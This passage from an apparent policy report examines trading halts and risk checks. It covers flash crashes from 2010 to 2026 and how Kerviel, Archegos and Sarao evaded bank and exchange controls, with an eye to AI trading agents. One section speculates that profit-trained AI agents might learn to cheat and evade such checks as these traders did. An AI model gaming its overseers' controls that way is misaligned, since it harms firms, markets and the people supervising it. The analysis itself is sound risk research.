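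High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand between them, so from 2:41 they were selling as well. Soon they were mostly trading contracts with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The sell program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, so all of this trading raised the amount it tried to sell. At its rate of 9 percent of volume, those 27,000 contracts alone would have added about 2,400.

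Waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, described the last half-second of the fall in an account that the SEC published. In that half-second, the price dropped 12.75 points on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. Stop orders caused the last 6 points of the drop, which took five milliseconds.

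At 2:45:28, CME's "stop logic" paused trading for five seconds. The exchange uses this control when stop orders would trade outside a preset range and set off more stop orders. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). More buyers appeared, and when trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose.

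The program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while prices were rising quickly because more people were willing to buy. The regulators credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess, and the timing supports them. But the control acts only after the price has moved to an extreme, when bargain hunters are most likely to come in anyway. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the E-mini's trading records, concluded that long-term buyers eventually stepped in and pushed prices up. With only one event, we can't tell how much sooner they came because of the pause.

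The stock market had no equivalent control across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile stocks, but only on its own venue. The market-wide halt was not triggered. It required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, but under the rules of the time that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m., so only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading at 2:45.

Many market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Around 2:45, many firms' systems paused at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how close their firms were to their risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some firms returned with smaller or worse quotes, and a significant number stayed out of the market.

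With so few buyers left, ordinary sell orders matched against "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Some shares traded at a cent or less, and others at $100,000. CME Group argued that its pause had stabilised the futures while the stock market, which had no such control, kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in saying so, but the regulators' timeline also shows some stocks falling further after the E-mini had begun to recover.

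By about 3:00 p.m. most prices were back to normal. More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, so someone who sold at 55 percent below it got no relief. The prospect of cancellation may have deepened the crash, since a market maker that bought shares at a very low price and resold them could end up owing shares if the exchange cancelled only its purchase.

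People still argue about the cause. Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex told Euromoney, in *Hot potato may be a red herring*, that the fund's program was not to blame. He pointed to a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and dumped them within 50 milliseconds. *The Flash Crash* found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the imbalance with orders he meant to cancel.

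CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the US Senate that the exchange had found no trading that appeared erroneous and had cancelled no futures trades. The market therefore fell very sharply without any obvious mistake that a pre-trade limit could have blocked. This supports the critics' claim that harm can build up while each firm keeps to its own rules, although an exchange-level check apparently helped end the fall within minutes.

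### 24 August 2015

After 2010, US regulators gave every large stock its own circuit breaker, and later replaced this with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The fund manager BlackRock called 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to judge these reforms, in *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015). BlackRock wasn't neutral, because it sells exchange-traded funds, the products that suffered most that day.

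An exchange-traded fund, like the index fund that Everbright's program traded, normally stays close in price to the shares it holds because market makers profit by trading on any gap. To do this, they need to know what those shares are worth and be able to trade them.

Fears about China's economy had pushed prices down before the market opened on Monday, August 24, 2015. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was more than 5 percent below its Friday close before 9:30 a.m., and E-mini futures had hit their 5 percent limit for trading outside regular hours. Because the futures could not trade below that limit, traders could not tell from their price how much lower sellers were prepared to go.

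Safeguards against a disorderly start kept nearly half of the underlying securities on the New York Stock Exchange from opening on time, InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Funds holding those shares were already trading. Market makers could neither value the funds reliably nor offset the risk of buying them, and the funds' prices dropped until they hit the LULD bands.

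Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Every pause closed a market that traders needed to price another. The SEC's chair told an advisory committee that some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*.

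The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because InvestmentNews also noted that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq-listed stock had opened on schedule. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pause. Nadig observed in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (2015) that the SEC's note sets out the data with little conjecture and no policy recommendations. The note therefore does not settle how much disruption the pauses caused and how much they prevented.

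The market-wide halt would have stopped trading in the shares and the funds together, but the S&P 500 did not fall by the 7 percent needed to trigger it. Instead, hundreds of separate pauses, each triggered by one product's price, left related products trading at different times. Most of the disruption ended within the first hour, and no large firm failed because of it.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

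The clearest case of a halt affecting a market it did not cover comes from currency trading. Most currency trading takes place directly between banks and other dealers or on dozens of electronic platforms, which no rule requires to have halts. In 2016, two of the biggest platforms, EBS and Thomson Reuters Matching, had some pre-trade controls but no circuit breakers. CME, an exchange where currency futures are traded, did have circuit breakers.

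On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar in under a minute, shortly after midnight in London, when few people trade it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the official account, *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016*, in 2017. It includes a timeline for the Reuters platform and the CME futures.

| London time | Futures on CME | Pound on Reuters |
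|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Open | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494, with traders still quoting normally |
| 00:07:15 | Ten-second pause begins | Reaches $1.24; the gap between buying and selling prices widens sharply |
| 00:07:29 | Hit the lower limit of $1.2217 and cannot trade below it | Still falling |
| 00:07:34 | At the limit | Reaches $1.20; buy orders run out on several platforms |
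| 00:07:41 | At the limit | Trades as low as $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 to 00:11:29 | Two-minute halt | Above the low, but with few orders on either side |
| 00:11:57 | Second ten-second pause begins | Still disrupted |
| About 00:20 | Settled | Settled 2.2 percent below the starting price |

CME normally handled only about 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading, but some automated market makers used its futures to get prices and offset their risk. When futures trading stopped, those firms had less information about what a pound was worth, and some stopped quoting. At its lowest point, the pound traded almost 6 percent below the futures price, which could not fall with it.

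The BIS concluded that the halts "may have further amplified the dysfunction" in the open market, but it could not separate the effect of the first pause from that of the large price fall before it. Quotes on Reuters had also begun to worsen about a second before the pause. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* puts more weight on the dealers, finding that investment banks and others made the crash worse by leaving the market. The two explanations are compatible, since losing a reference price is one reason a dealer might leave.

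The loop came largely from options. Dealers who had sold options on the pound needed to sell pounds as the price fell to keep their risk steady, and some did this automatically. Using data from 12 active banks, the BIS estimated that options hedging and clients' orders could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales over the whole fall. Only a little over £2 billion changed hands on CME and Reuters in the ten minutes around the crash. The estimated need to sell levelled off at about the price where the pound stopped falling, so the crash probably ended partly because the automatic sellers had finished.

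Individual firms also stopped their own systems for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart them. Those controls probably limited the firms' losses, and the BIS found no material losses at any systemically important institution. Some market participants credited this to lessons from January 2015, when the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc and the currency rose about 41 percent in 20 minutes. The BIS also warned that firms could respond to the sterling crash by making their systems withdraw even sooner, which would make sense for each firm but harm the market as a whole.

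### Crypto, 10 October 2025

The system that protects crypto exchanges from customers' losses also creates a loop of forced selling. The exchanges let customers hold positions many times larger than their deposits, and automatically close, or liquidate, any position whose deposit has nearly run out. A customer with a position ten times the deposit loses the whole deposit if the price falls about 10 percent, and the forced sale pushes the price towards the level at which the next customer is liquidated. The exchanges trade around the clock and have no trading halt that covers all of them.

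On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded. The true figure is uncertain because not all exchanges publish every liquidation.

When some exchanges could not close losing positions at prices that covered the loss, they turned to auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes other customers' winning positions. This protected the exchanges but moved the stress to traders who had bet correctly. Some of them had held those positions to offset losses on coins they owned elsewhere, and were left exposed to the fall in prices.

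Reference prices also caused problems here. A token called USDe, which normally trades close to a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much nearer a dollar on some other venues. Customers had posted the token as security for their positions, and Binance valued it at the price on its own platform. Some customers therefore lost positions because of a price drop largely confined to Binance, which later compensated them.

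News started the fall and automatic selling made it larger, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Prices partly rebounded after the wave of liquidations. If one exchange had halted, the same coins would have kept trading on the others, and its customers could not have added to their deposits or reduced their positions there during the halt.

### Markets with and without halts

Defenders of trading halts often point out that prices recovered after the halt. To judge whether the halt caused the recovery, we need to know what prices do without one. The BIS report allows a rough comparison because it lists several other sudden moves in currencies and US government bonds.

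| Market | Halt | Size of the move | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 6 May 2010 | Five-second pause | Over 5 percent in four and a half minutes | Began at the pause |
| US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | None in the futures | Ten-year yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points | Yield closed only slightly lower on the day |
| Swiss franc, 15 January 2015 | Futures only | About 41 percent in 20 minutes | Over 60 percent of the move within another 20 minutes |
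| New Zealand dollar, 24 August 2015 | None listed | About 10 percent in two minutes | About all of it within 35 minutes |
| South African rand, 10 January 2016 | None listed | About 8 percent in ten minutes | 75 percent within four hours |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Futures only | About 9 percent in under a minute | All but 2.2 percent within about 13 minutes |

Prices recovered in every case, with or without a halt, so a recovery after a halt is weak evidence that the halt caused it. The recoveries also don't show that halts are useless, because analysts call a fall a flash crash only if the price comes back. A fall that automated selling made permanent would probably enter the record as an ordinary bad day.

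The causes also differed. The franc rose because a central bank changed its policy, and the same bank then calmed the market by trading within a range of prices. The New Zealand dollar's fall was another case of stress spreading into a market with no common halt. It came on the morning of the US stock market's troubles in August 2015, when dealers could not offset risks across markets quickly enough and stopped quoting.

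In the 2014 bond episode, futures traded throughout, the gap between buying and selling prices stayed fairly narrow, and prices rarely jumped from one trade to the next. In the sterling crash, futures were halted repeatedly, the gap was wide, and at moments there were no buyers at all. But the bond market is much bigger, and its crash came at a busy time of day. It also took about a week to return to normal, while sterling trading had largely recovered by the next day.

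In these cases, a halt seems to help when it is brief and covers the market where the selling is concentrated, as with the E-mini. It is more likely to do harm when it closes one part of a group of linked markets and leaves traders in the rest without a price they rely on. The BIS noted that halts in some venues but not others may have worsened both the August 2015 crash and the sterling crash. AI agents that trade across many linked markets would make this problem more common, unless exchanges coordinated their halts.

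### South Korea, November 2026

South Korea's stock exchange has repeatedly halted trading across the market in 2026, during a long fall in technology shares. Its main index, the KOSPI, reached its high for the year on 22 June. Four days later the exchange called its fifth market-wide halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

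The sell-off of 5 and 6 November followed the US midterm elections. Investors already doubted that investment in AI would pay off, and they worried that the Democrats, who had won, would slow the building of AI data centres. The Standard (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and companies in the S&P 500 lost about $3 trillion in value. The KOSPI fell 5.28 percent on Thursday 5 November, which was not enough to trigger a trading halt.

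On Friday the KOSPI opened about 2 percent down at 9:01 a.m. and within two minutes was down more than 8 percent, the level that triggers a halt. The exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes from 9:03. The news agency Yonhap, in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), counted this as the tenth halt of the year, while other outlets counted it as the eleventh. The index fell as much as 8.7 percent that day and closed down 6.02 percent, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. It had regained about a third of its largest loss by the close, but the government had also held an emergency meeting, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the halt.

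The halt triggered as designed when the price reached the threshold. It provides little evidence about automated failure, because no one has identified a faulty program or a runaway loop behind the fall. The earlier price is a reasonable guide to where the price should return after a program sends mistaken orders, but if investors have changed their minds about future profits, the lower price may be right, and a recovery would not show that the halt had contained anything. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix together make up more than half of the index, so bad news about memory chips can bring the whole market close to a halt.

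Automated selling may still have made the fall larger. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the investment bank Saxo, told Reuters that selling can reinforce itself when many investors close their positions together, particularly if they have borrowed and lenders force them to sell. Measuring this would require records of who sold and why, which the news reports don't contain. The same difficulty applies to China's short-lived halts of January 2016 and to the four US market-wide halts of March 2020, which exchanges reviewed in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's report (2021).

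The later curbs that the Korean press reported that month, up to 23 November, were sidecars, a milder type. A sidecar stops only program trading, meaning computerised orders for baskets of shares, for five minutes. Like the halts, it responds only to price, taking effect when futures on the KOSPI 200 index have been down at least 5 percent for a minute.

On 20 November the KOSPI was down 4.54 percent a minute after the sidecar began (Korea JoongAng Daily, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for Kospi on sharp fall*), and it closed down 5.21 percent. On 23 November it was down 5.11 percent a minute after the sidecar began (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026), but the loss had narrowed to 3.19 percent shortly before the close (International Business Times, *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt*, 2026). The market fell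 further after the first sidecar and partly recovered after the second, but two cases are too few to show whether either sidecar made a difference.

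## Case reports of people who got past the checks

Unlike the programs in these accidents, some people have deliberately tried to get past checks, and official or commissioned inquiries explain how three of them succeeded. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid bets that cost it €4.9 billion in 2008. Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, collapsed in 2021 and cost the Swiss bank Credit Suisse $5.5 billion. Navinder Sarao, trading from London, manipulated US stock index futures for about five years. In each case, somebody noticed warning signs months or years before the end, but nobody followed them up far enough to stop what was happening.

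### Kerviel and the records he could edit

Kerviel quoted prices for turbo warrants, a kind of option that Société Générale sold to clients, and was supposed to offset the risk. His whole desk could hold a net position of at most €125 million. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors, he began hiding modest positions in shares in 2005 and moved on to large ones in index futures in January 2007.

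| Date | Hidden position in index futures | Multiple of the desk's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | €850 million | 7 |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion | 21 |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion | 45 |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion | 224 |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion | 240 |
| 31 December 2007 | None | 0 |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion | 392 |

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, made €1.5 billion from unauthorized trades in 2007 and had to hide the profit as well as the trades. The bank then lost €6.4 billion closing his January 2008 position over three days, for a net loss of €4.9 billion after the 2007 gain.

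The position limit failed because the bank compared it with the net position in its own trading system, which was accurate only if traders recorded their trades honestly. Kerviel entered false trades that seemed to offset his real ones, so the system showed little risk. His manager regularly checked the desk's net position against the limit, as required, and saw nothing wrong.

Reconciliation should have worked better, since a false trade has no matching record elsewhere. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. But staff treated each mismatch as a bookkeeping problem. Kerviel would explain it, or cancel or change the entry, and the mismatch went away. He backed up his explanations with forged emails seven times. The control staff mostly followed their procedures, which did not require them to verify what he told them or to report a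 large anomaly to a superior. Nobody routinely reviewed cancelled trades, and the alerts were spread over several teams, so few people saw how many there were.

The bank also held evidence that Kerviel could not edit, because his futures were real and the firm that cleared them demanded deposits. From April 2007 his main account made up about a quarter of the deposits that the bank's equities division owed that firm, and in early November as much as 60 percent. The team that paid the deposits was responsible only for covering the total. A monthly breakdown of the cost went to one manager, five levels above Kerviel. In November the futures exchange Eurex wrote twice to ask about his trading and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion, but his direct manager did not react.

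A routine capital calculation exposed Kerviel. Banks must hold capital against the risk that the other party to a trade will fail to pay, and in early January 2008 some of his false trades named an outside firm as the other party. A risk report on 7 January showed a huge exposure to that firm. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk staff closed the matter the next day. But the team calculating the bank's capital was using data sent on 8 January, which still included the trades. On 15 January its figures came out far too high. Accounting staff did not understand Kerviel's explanations and kept asking. On 19 January a colleague checked with the supposed other party and learned that the trades were fictitious, and the bank found the full position a day later.

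Kerviel's case gives some support to the argument that a failure has to get past several independent checks. The check that worked used a copy of the records that he could not change, and a colleague confirmed the fraud by phoning someone outside the bank. But the bank took a year from his first very large position to catch him, and a similar call could have exposed him at any time.

The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in presenting Kerviel as a skilled deceiver. He has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* describes a report that cast doubt on their denial, citing the number of alerts in 2007. If Kerviel is right, the case mainly shows managers choosing not to use the checks, rather than a trader evading them.

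Even by the bank's own account, supervision was weak. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007 and had no replacement until April, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main unit. His declared earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007 without a detailed review. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers also investigated and found that the bank had not expanded its control staff in line with its trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article on the news site Risk.net.

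### Archegos and the total that no bank could see

Archegos was Bill Hwang's family office, a firm that invested his own wealth. It invested much of its money through swaps with several banks. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gains on a share, and the client pays the bank any losses, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, and the client deposits margin in case it can't pay. The client gets the risk and reward of a large shareholding without appearing on the company's list of shareholders.

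Each bank could see its own swaps with Archegos but not the other banks'. In a hypothetical case, 10 million shares of a company trade each day, and a bank holds 5 million against a client's swaps. If the client defaults, the bank can sell a million shares a day, a tenth of the usual volume, and finish in five days. If six banks each hold 5 million shares for the same client, selling at the same combined rate would take them 30 days. Each bank would want to sell before the others did, and the price would fall much further than any of them had allowed for when setting its margin.

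This blind spot explains only part of Credit Suisse's loss, because the bank also ignored what it could see. A board committee hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, which led to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Archegos had been depositing about 20 percent of the value of its swaps. In 2019 it asked for a lower rate, arguing that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5 percent. The deposit was fixed in dollars when each swap began, so a $7.5 million deposit on $100 million of shares would fall to 3.75 percent of their value if the shares doubled.

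In return, Credit Suisse had obtained the right to demand more margin whenever Archegos's holding of a share became too large relative to the daily trading in it. That happened regularly, but the bank never used the right. The investigators thought it feared alienating the client. Archegos also persistently exceeded the bank's exposure limits during 2020. The investigators found no fraud by the bank's staff and concluded that the risk systems had identified the danger, but the staff did not act on the information they had.

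It was also unclear who was supposed to act. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* that senior management did not know about the exposure until Archegos collapsed. Two executives who jointly ran the division each believed the other was in charge of the business concerned, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*.

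In the week of 22 March 2021, several shares that Archegos held fell steeply, especially those of the media company ViacomCBS. Archegos could not meet its banks' margin calls and defaulted on 25 March, according to Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses*. No check had stopped the problem before the fall in prices exposed it. The Japanese bank Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*, so Nomura and Credit Suisse alone lost more than $8 billion.

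In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud, partly because Archegos had misled banks about its holdings, so the case is evidence about deliberate evasion as well as careless lending. It also supports the critics' claim that firms are slow to apply their risk controls when a competitor might take the business. Knowing Archegos's total holdings might not have saved Credit Suisse, which had tolerated repeated breaches of its own limits, but a more cautious bank might have used the information to demand more margin or refuse the trades.

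### Sarao and the price moves too small to notice

Sarao made money by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would react to supply or demand that wasn't there. He traded the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. The facts are unusually well established because Sarao admitted them in the CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) and pleaded guilty in a related criminal case. CFTC (2016) announced both.

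The order covers three periods between April 2010 and April 2015, in which Sarao actively traded the E-mini on more than 800 days. When his main program was running, it displayed an average of about $129 million in sell orders that he did not want filled. The price fell by an average of slightly more than one tick, the smallest amount it can move. With the index at 1,200, one tick is about 0.02 percent. Today's market-wide halt requires a fall of 7 percent, or 336 ticks at that level. A manipulator who wants to continue for years has good reason to keep price moves small, so we should not expect halts to catch this kind of harm.

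The other checks had little to detect. Sarao normally held no contracts at the end of the day, so he built up no lasting position that a limit could catch. His completed trades were real, so the records matched. Each order looked ordinary on its own, and honest traders also cancel orders constantly. His were illegal because of his intent when he placed them, which no automatic check on price or size can detect. The CFTC's evidence of intent included his emails to the programmers who built his software.

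Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports that the exchange, CME, questioned Sarao in March 2010, and that he replied that he was showing a friend what high-frequency traders did. On 6 May 2010, CME reminded him that traders must enter orders in good faith. The flash crash happened that day, and Sarao later admitted that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Police arrested him almost five years later. Lawyers for an anonymous trader said that their client had studied the market's order records and reported the pattern to the CFTC.

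The court ordered Sarao to give up $12.9 million, the profit it attributed to three of his techniques, and to pay a penalty of $25.7 million. JD Supra's *Between Bridges* (2015) reports that the CFTC had originally alleged profits of more than $40 million from related trading. Many traders lost money by buying or selling at slightly wrong prices, but the order does not estimate their losses.

### Why the wider system survived

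Société Générale survived, and Sarao's gains were tiny compared with the market he traded in. Archegos, however, fails two of the three containment tests because it collapsed and seriously harmed other institutions. The earlier prices of the shares it held are a poor baseline for the remaining test, since its own buying had helped to raise them. Still, no wider financial crisis followed any of the three cases.

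The main reason in the two banking cases was that both banks had enough capital to absorb losses of several billion. Credit Suisse still made a profit in the second quarter of 2021, although it was almost 80 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem* (2021). UBS took the bank over in 2023, after further losses and a run by its clients, so the Archegos loss was one of several events that weakened the bank.

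Margin also helped protect the people on the other side of Kerviel's trades, although it failed to warn his managers. Société Générale had to cover his real futures as he traded, and in the first 18 days of January 2008 it made five cash payments of more than €500 million each towards deposits. His counterparties therefore did not have to rely on his false records.

Luck also limited the loss. Kerviel's final position was larger than the bank's market value (eWeek, *Report Suggests Société Générale Bank Controls Subverted*, 2008), and the bank lost about 13 percent of the position's value in closing it. If prices had moved twice as far against the bank, it would have lost nearly €13 billion. If Kerviel had disguised the January trades differently, the capital calculation might have shown nothing unusual, and he could have kept adding to them.

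A bank's capital is the protection least likely to depend on who or what caused the loss, so in that respect defenders of the checks can apply these cases to AI agents. But only a few banks had to absorb losses in each case. If agents sharing a model lost money at many banks in the same week, those banks would all draw on their capital at once, and none would be well placed to buy what the others had to sell.

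### What regulators and banks changed

Société Générale tightened its computer security and revised its alert procedures so that warnings would reach managers at the right level, according to its *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). These changes address a weakness, but they would help only firms that adopted them, and Credit Suisse's staff ignored clear warnings 13 years later.

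In December 2021, the SEC proposed a more general remedy for swaps. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* explains that anyone with a large position in swaps on a company's shares or debt would have had to report it to the SEC, which would have made it public. According to a summary by the hedge fund association AIMA, the report would have named the holder and included related holdings, such as the shares themselves. A bank could then have looked up much of what a client held elsewhere.

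The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025, *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule*; Free Writings, 2025). Regulators are better informed than they were in March 2021, because since that November dealers have had to report these swaps to databases that the SEC can search. The SEC could now try to add up one client's positions across banks, but the banks, which set the margin and bear the loss, still cannot do so.

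Even the withdrawn rule would have been a poor fit for the critics' worry about many institutions, because it would have revealed one owner with a large position. If AI agents at 50 unrelated firms each built up a small position in the same shares, none might be large enough to report. Nobody would then know the total, whereas Archegos at least knew its own.

Enforcement against spoofing has become faster in at least some cases. A US law expressly banning it took effect in July 2011, and Sarao continued spoofing for almost four more years. Soon after his arrest, the CFTC brought a case against two traders in the United Arab Emirates over trading that was only a few months old, according to The National Law Review's *CFTC Takes Quick Action Against UAE Traders for Alleged Spoofing*. This one case shows that regulators can spot spoofing sooner, but it doesn't show what share of it they find.

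### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Kerviel had advantages that a firm could deny to an AI agent. He could create and cancel entries in the records that other people used to check him. He knew when the checks took place, and he had friends in the control departments. The inspectors suspected that an assistant whose job included checking his trades had helped him, but left that for the courts to decide. An agent that can only send orders, through a gateway that keeps its own log, would lack most of these advantages. Its owner could also test it on invented opportunities to cheat, which is harder with an employee.

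People also had personal reasons to cheat. Kerviel asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007, ten times what he had received the year before. An AI agent gets no bonus, but if its developers train it on reported profit, they could also encourage it to cheat. Hwang had influence over Credit Suisse because he was a valuable client, and a firm that used AI agents to trade could have just as much.

In other ways the human cases probably understate the problem. The inspectors thought keeping up the false trades must have been a lot of work for Kerviel. He was reluctant to take holidays, and a senior manager raised this with him four times. Banks make traders take leave partly because a hidden position is hard to maintain while away. Software doesn't take holidays, so that check would be useless against it. An agent could also watch for small opportunities in thousands of securities at once, whereas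 Sarao concentrated on one contract and switched his programs on and off with a mouse.

Like the accident reports, these cases can't be used to estimate how often the checks succeed, but they show that people can evade them without extraordinary ability. Kerviel was a fairly junior trader, and Sarao ran a one-man company with software that he paid programmers to adapt. An AI agent whose owner gave it similar access would not need to be cleverer than either of them to cause similar trouble.

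## Statistical studies of trading halts

The accident reports describe a few famous days, but exchanges halt trading in individual shares thousands of times a year. On the London Stock Exchange, circuit breakers triggered 20,349 times between January 2014 and June 2015. Economists can use these routine halts to study what usually happens after a halt, but what the halt itself causes is much harder to establish, because exchanges halt trading only when prices are already moving sharply.

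To measure the effect of a trading halt, researchers need to compare the halted share with one that moved just as sharply but was not halted. Suppose a share's price normally swings by 1 percent in ten minutes, and a burst of selling raises that to 5 percent. Without a halt, the swings would have fallen to 2 percent over the next ten minutes. If the exchange halts trading and the swings afterwards are 2 percent, the halt has made no difference. But a researcher who compares the share before and after the halt will credit the halt with the whole drop from 5 to 2 percent, while one who compares it with an ordinary share will find swings twice the normal size and may blame the halt for them.

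Most of the studies measure volatility (how much the price swings) and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is a cost of trading). Several also measure price discovery, or how quickly the price settles at a level that reflects what traders know.

### Before and after a halt in Europe

In their ESMA working paper, Guillaumie and colleagues used a commercial data feed to find 8,896 circuit-breaker halts on 20 EU trading venues in the last nine months of 2016. Their main results cover the 4,250 that remained after they dropped halts near the open or close and any that came within ten minutes of another in the same share.

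Volatility was on average 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) lower over the ten minutes after a halt than over the ten minutes before, a difference of less than one cent on a €50 share. It did not change significantly over the first two minutes. Spreads widened by 3.4 basis points over the first two minutes and by 0.8 over ten.

Ten minutes after a halt, about a fifth of the price move before it had reversed for large companies. Across all the shares, prices had on average stayed where the move had taken them, as we would expect if many of these halts interrupted reactions to news. EU venues usually restart trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. The researchers estimated that these auctions resolved 34 percent of the remaining uncertainty about the price, compared with 12 percent for routine midday auctions. The two kinds of auction aren't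 closely comparable, though, because there is usually less news to absorb at midday.

Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show what would have happened without the halts. They considered using near misses, where a price almost reached its threshold, but only about half of the venues publish their thresholds. They also considered using similar shares that kept trading, but those shares can be affected too, as one of their own examples shows. On 22 November 2016, a false report about the French construction company Vinci cut its share price by 19 percent in seven minutes. Shares in Eiffage, another construction company, fell about 3 percent although the report did not concern it, and trading in them increased while Vinci's were halted. Eiffage's trading therefore could not show how Vinci would have traded without a halt. Two of Vinci's three halts also came while its price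 was recovering, because circuit breakers respond to large corrections as well as large errors.

The results looked better on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU. The researchers counted 1,250 halts, more than half of them within ten minutes of another in the same share. After a series of halts, volatility was 24 basis points lower than before, and spreads were 60 basis points narrower. But a series ends only when a share has gone ten minutes without another halt, so the method necessarily compares a panic with a calmer period.

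The FCA's study of London halts has the same weakness, because its results would look much the same whether the halts had helped or done nothing. Markets Media's *FCA* (2017) reproduces the analysis, which used the regulator's own trading records. Of 397 halts in the shares of large and medium-sized companies, the regulator selected 51 that followed sharp falls and that it could not tie to news. These are closer to the accidents in the earlier sections than most of ESMA's sample is. Volatility rose before the halt and jumped again in the minute after trading resumed. Spreads also widened on reopening, then quickly returned to normal.

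The FCA could also see who was trading. As prices fell, high-frequency firms were buying overall and large investment banks were selling, although some of the banks' orders may have come from high-frequency clients. In these cases the high-frequency firms' trading tended to slow the fall.

### Nasdaq pauses and earlier price moves

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared trading pauses with large price moves from before the US introduced pauses for single stocks in June 2010. From the 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq over the next four years, they kept 195 that had enough trading around them and were not within two hours of another pause. They then searched the same stocks' records from January 2009 to May 2010 for moves of more than 5 percent in five minutes and found 1,755, about nine for each pause. They measured how trading changed around the pauses and subtracted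 how it had changed around the comparison moves, a method called difference-in-differences.

Hautsch and Horvath found that volatility was about twice as high after a trading pause as after a comparison price move without one, and it stayed higher for about half an hour. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for the following hour. They concluded that pauses amplify volatility instead of calming the market.

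Price discovery improved, at least after sharp rises. Without a pause, the price typically kept rising for several minutes before it settled. During a pause, traders could still post orders, and within about a minute those orders indicated the level at which the price later settled. After sharp falls, the price settled quickly with or without a pause. These results exclude 37 pauses after which the price did not settle within an hour.

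Hautsch and Horvath may have compared the pauses with price moves that were too small. They matched each pause to moves of more than 5 percent in the same stock and the same direction, but the first version of the rule, which regulators began to replace in April 2013, required a move of 10 percent for a pause. Some paused stocks had therefore probably moved much further than their matches, which could explain part of the extra volatility.

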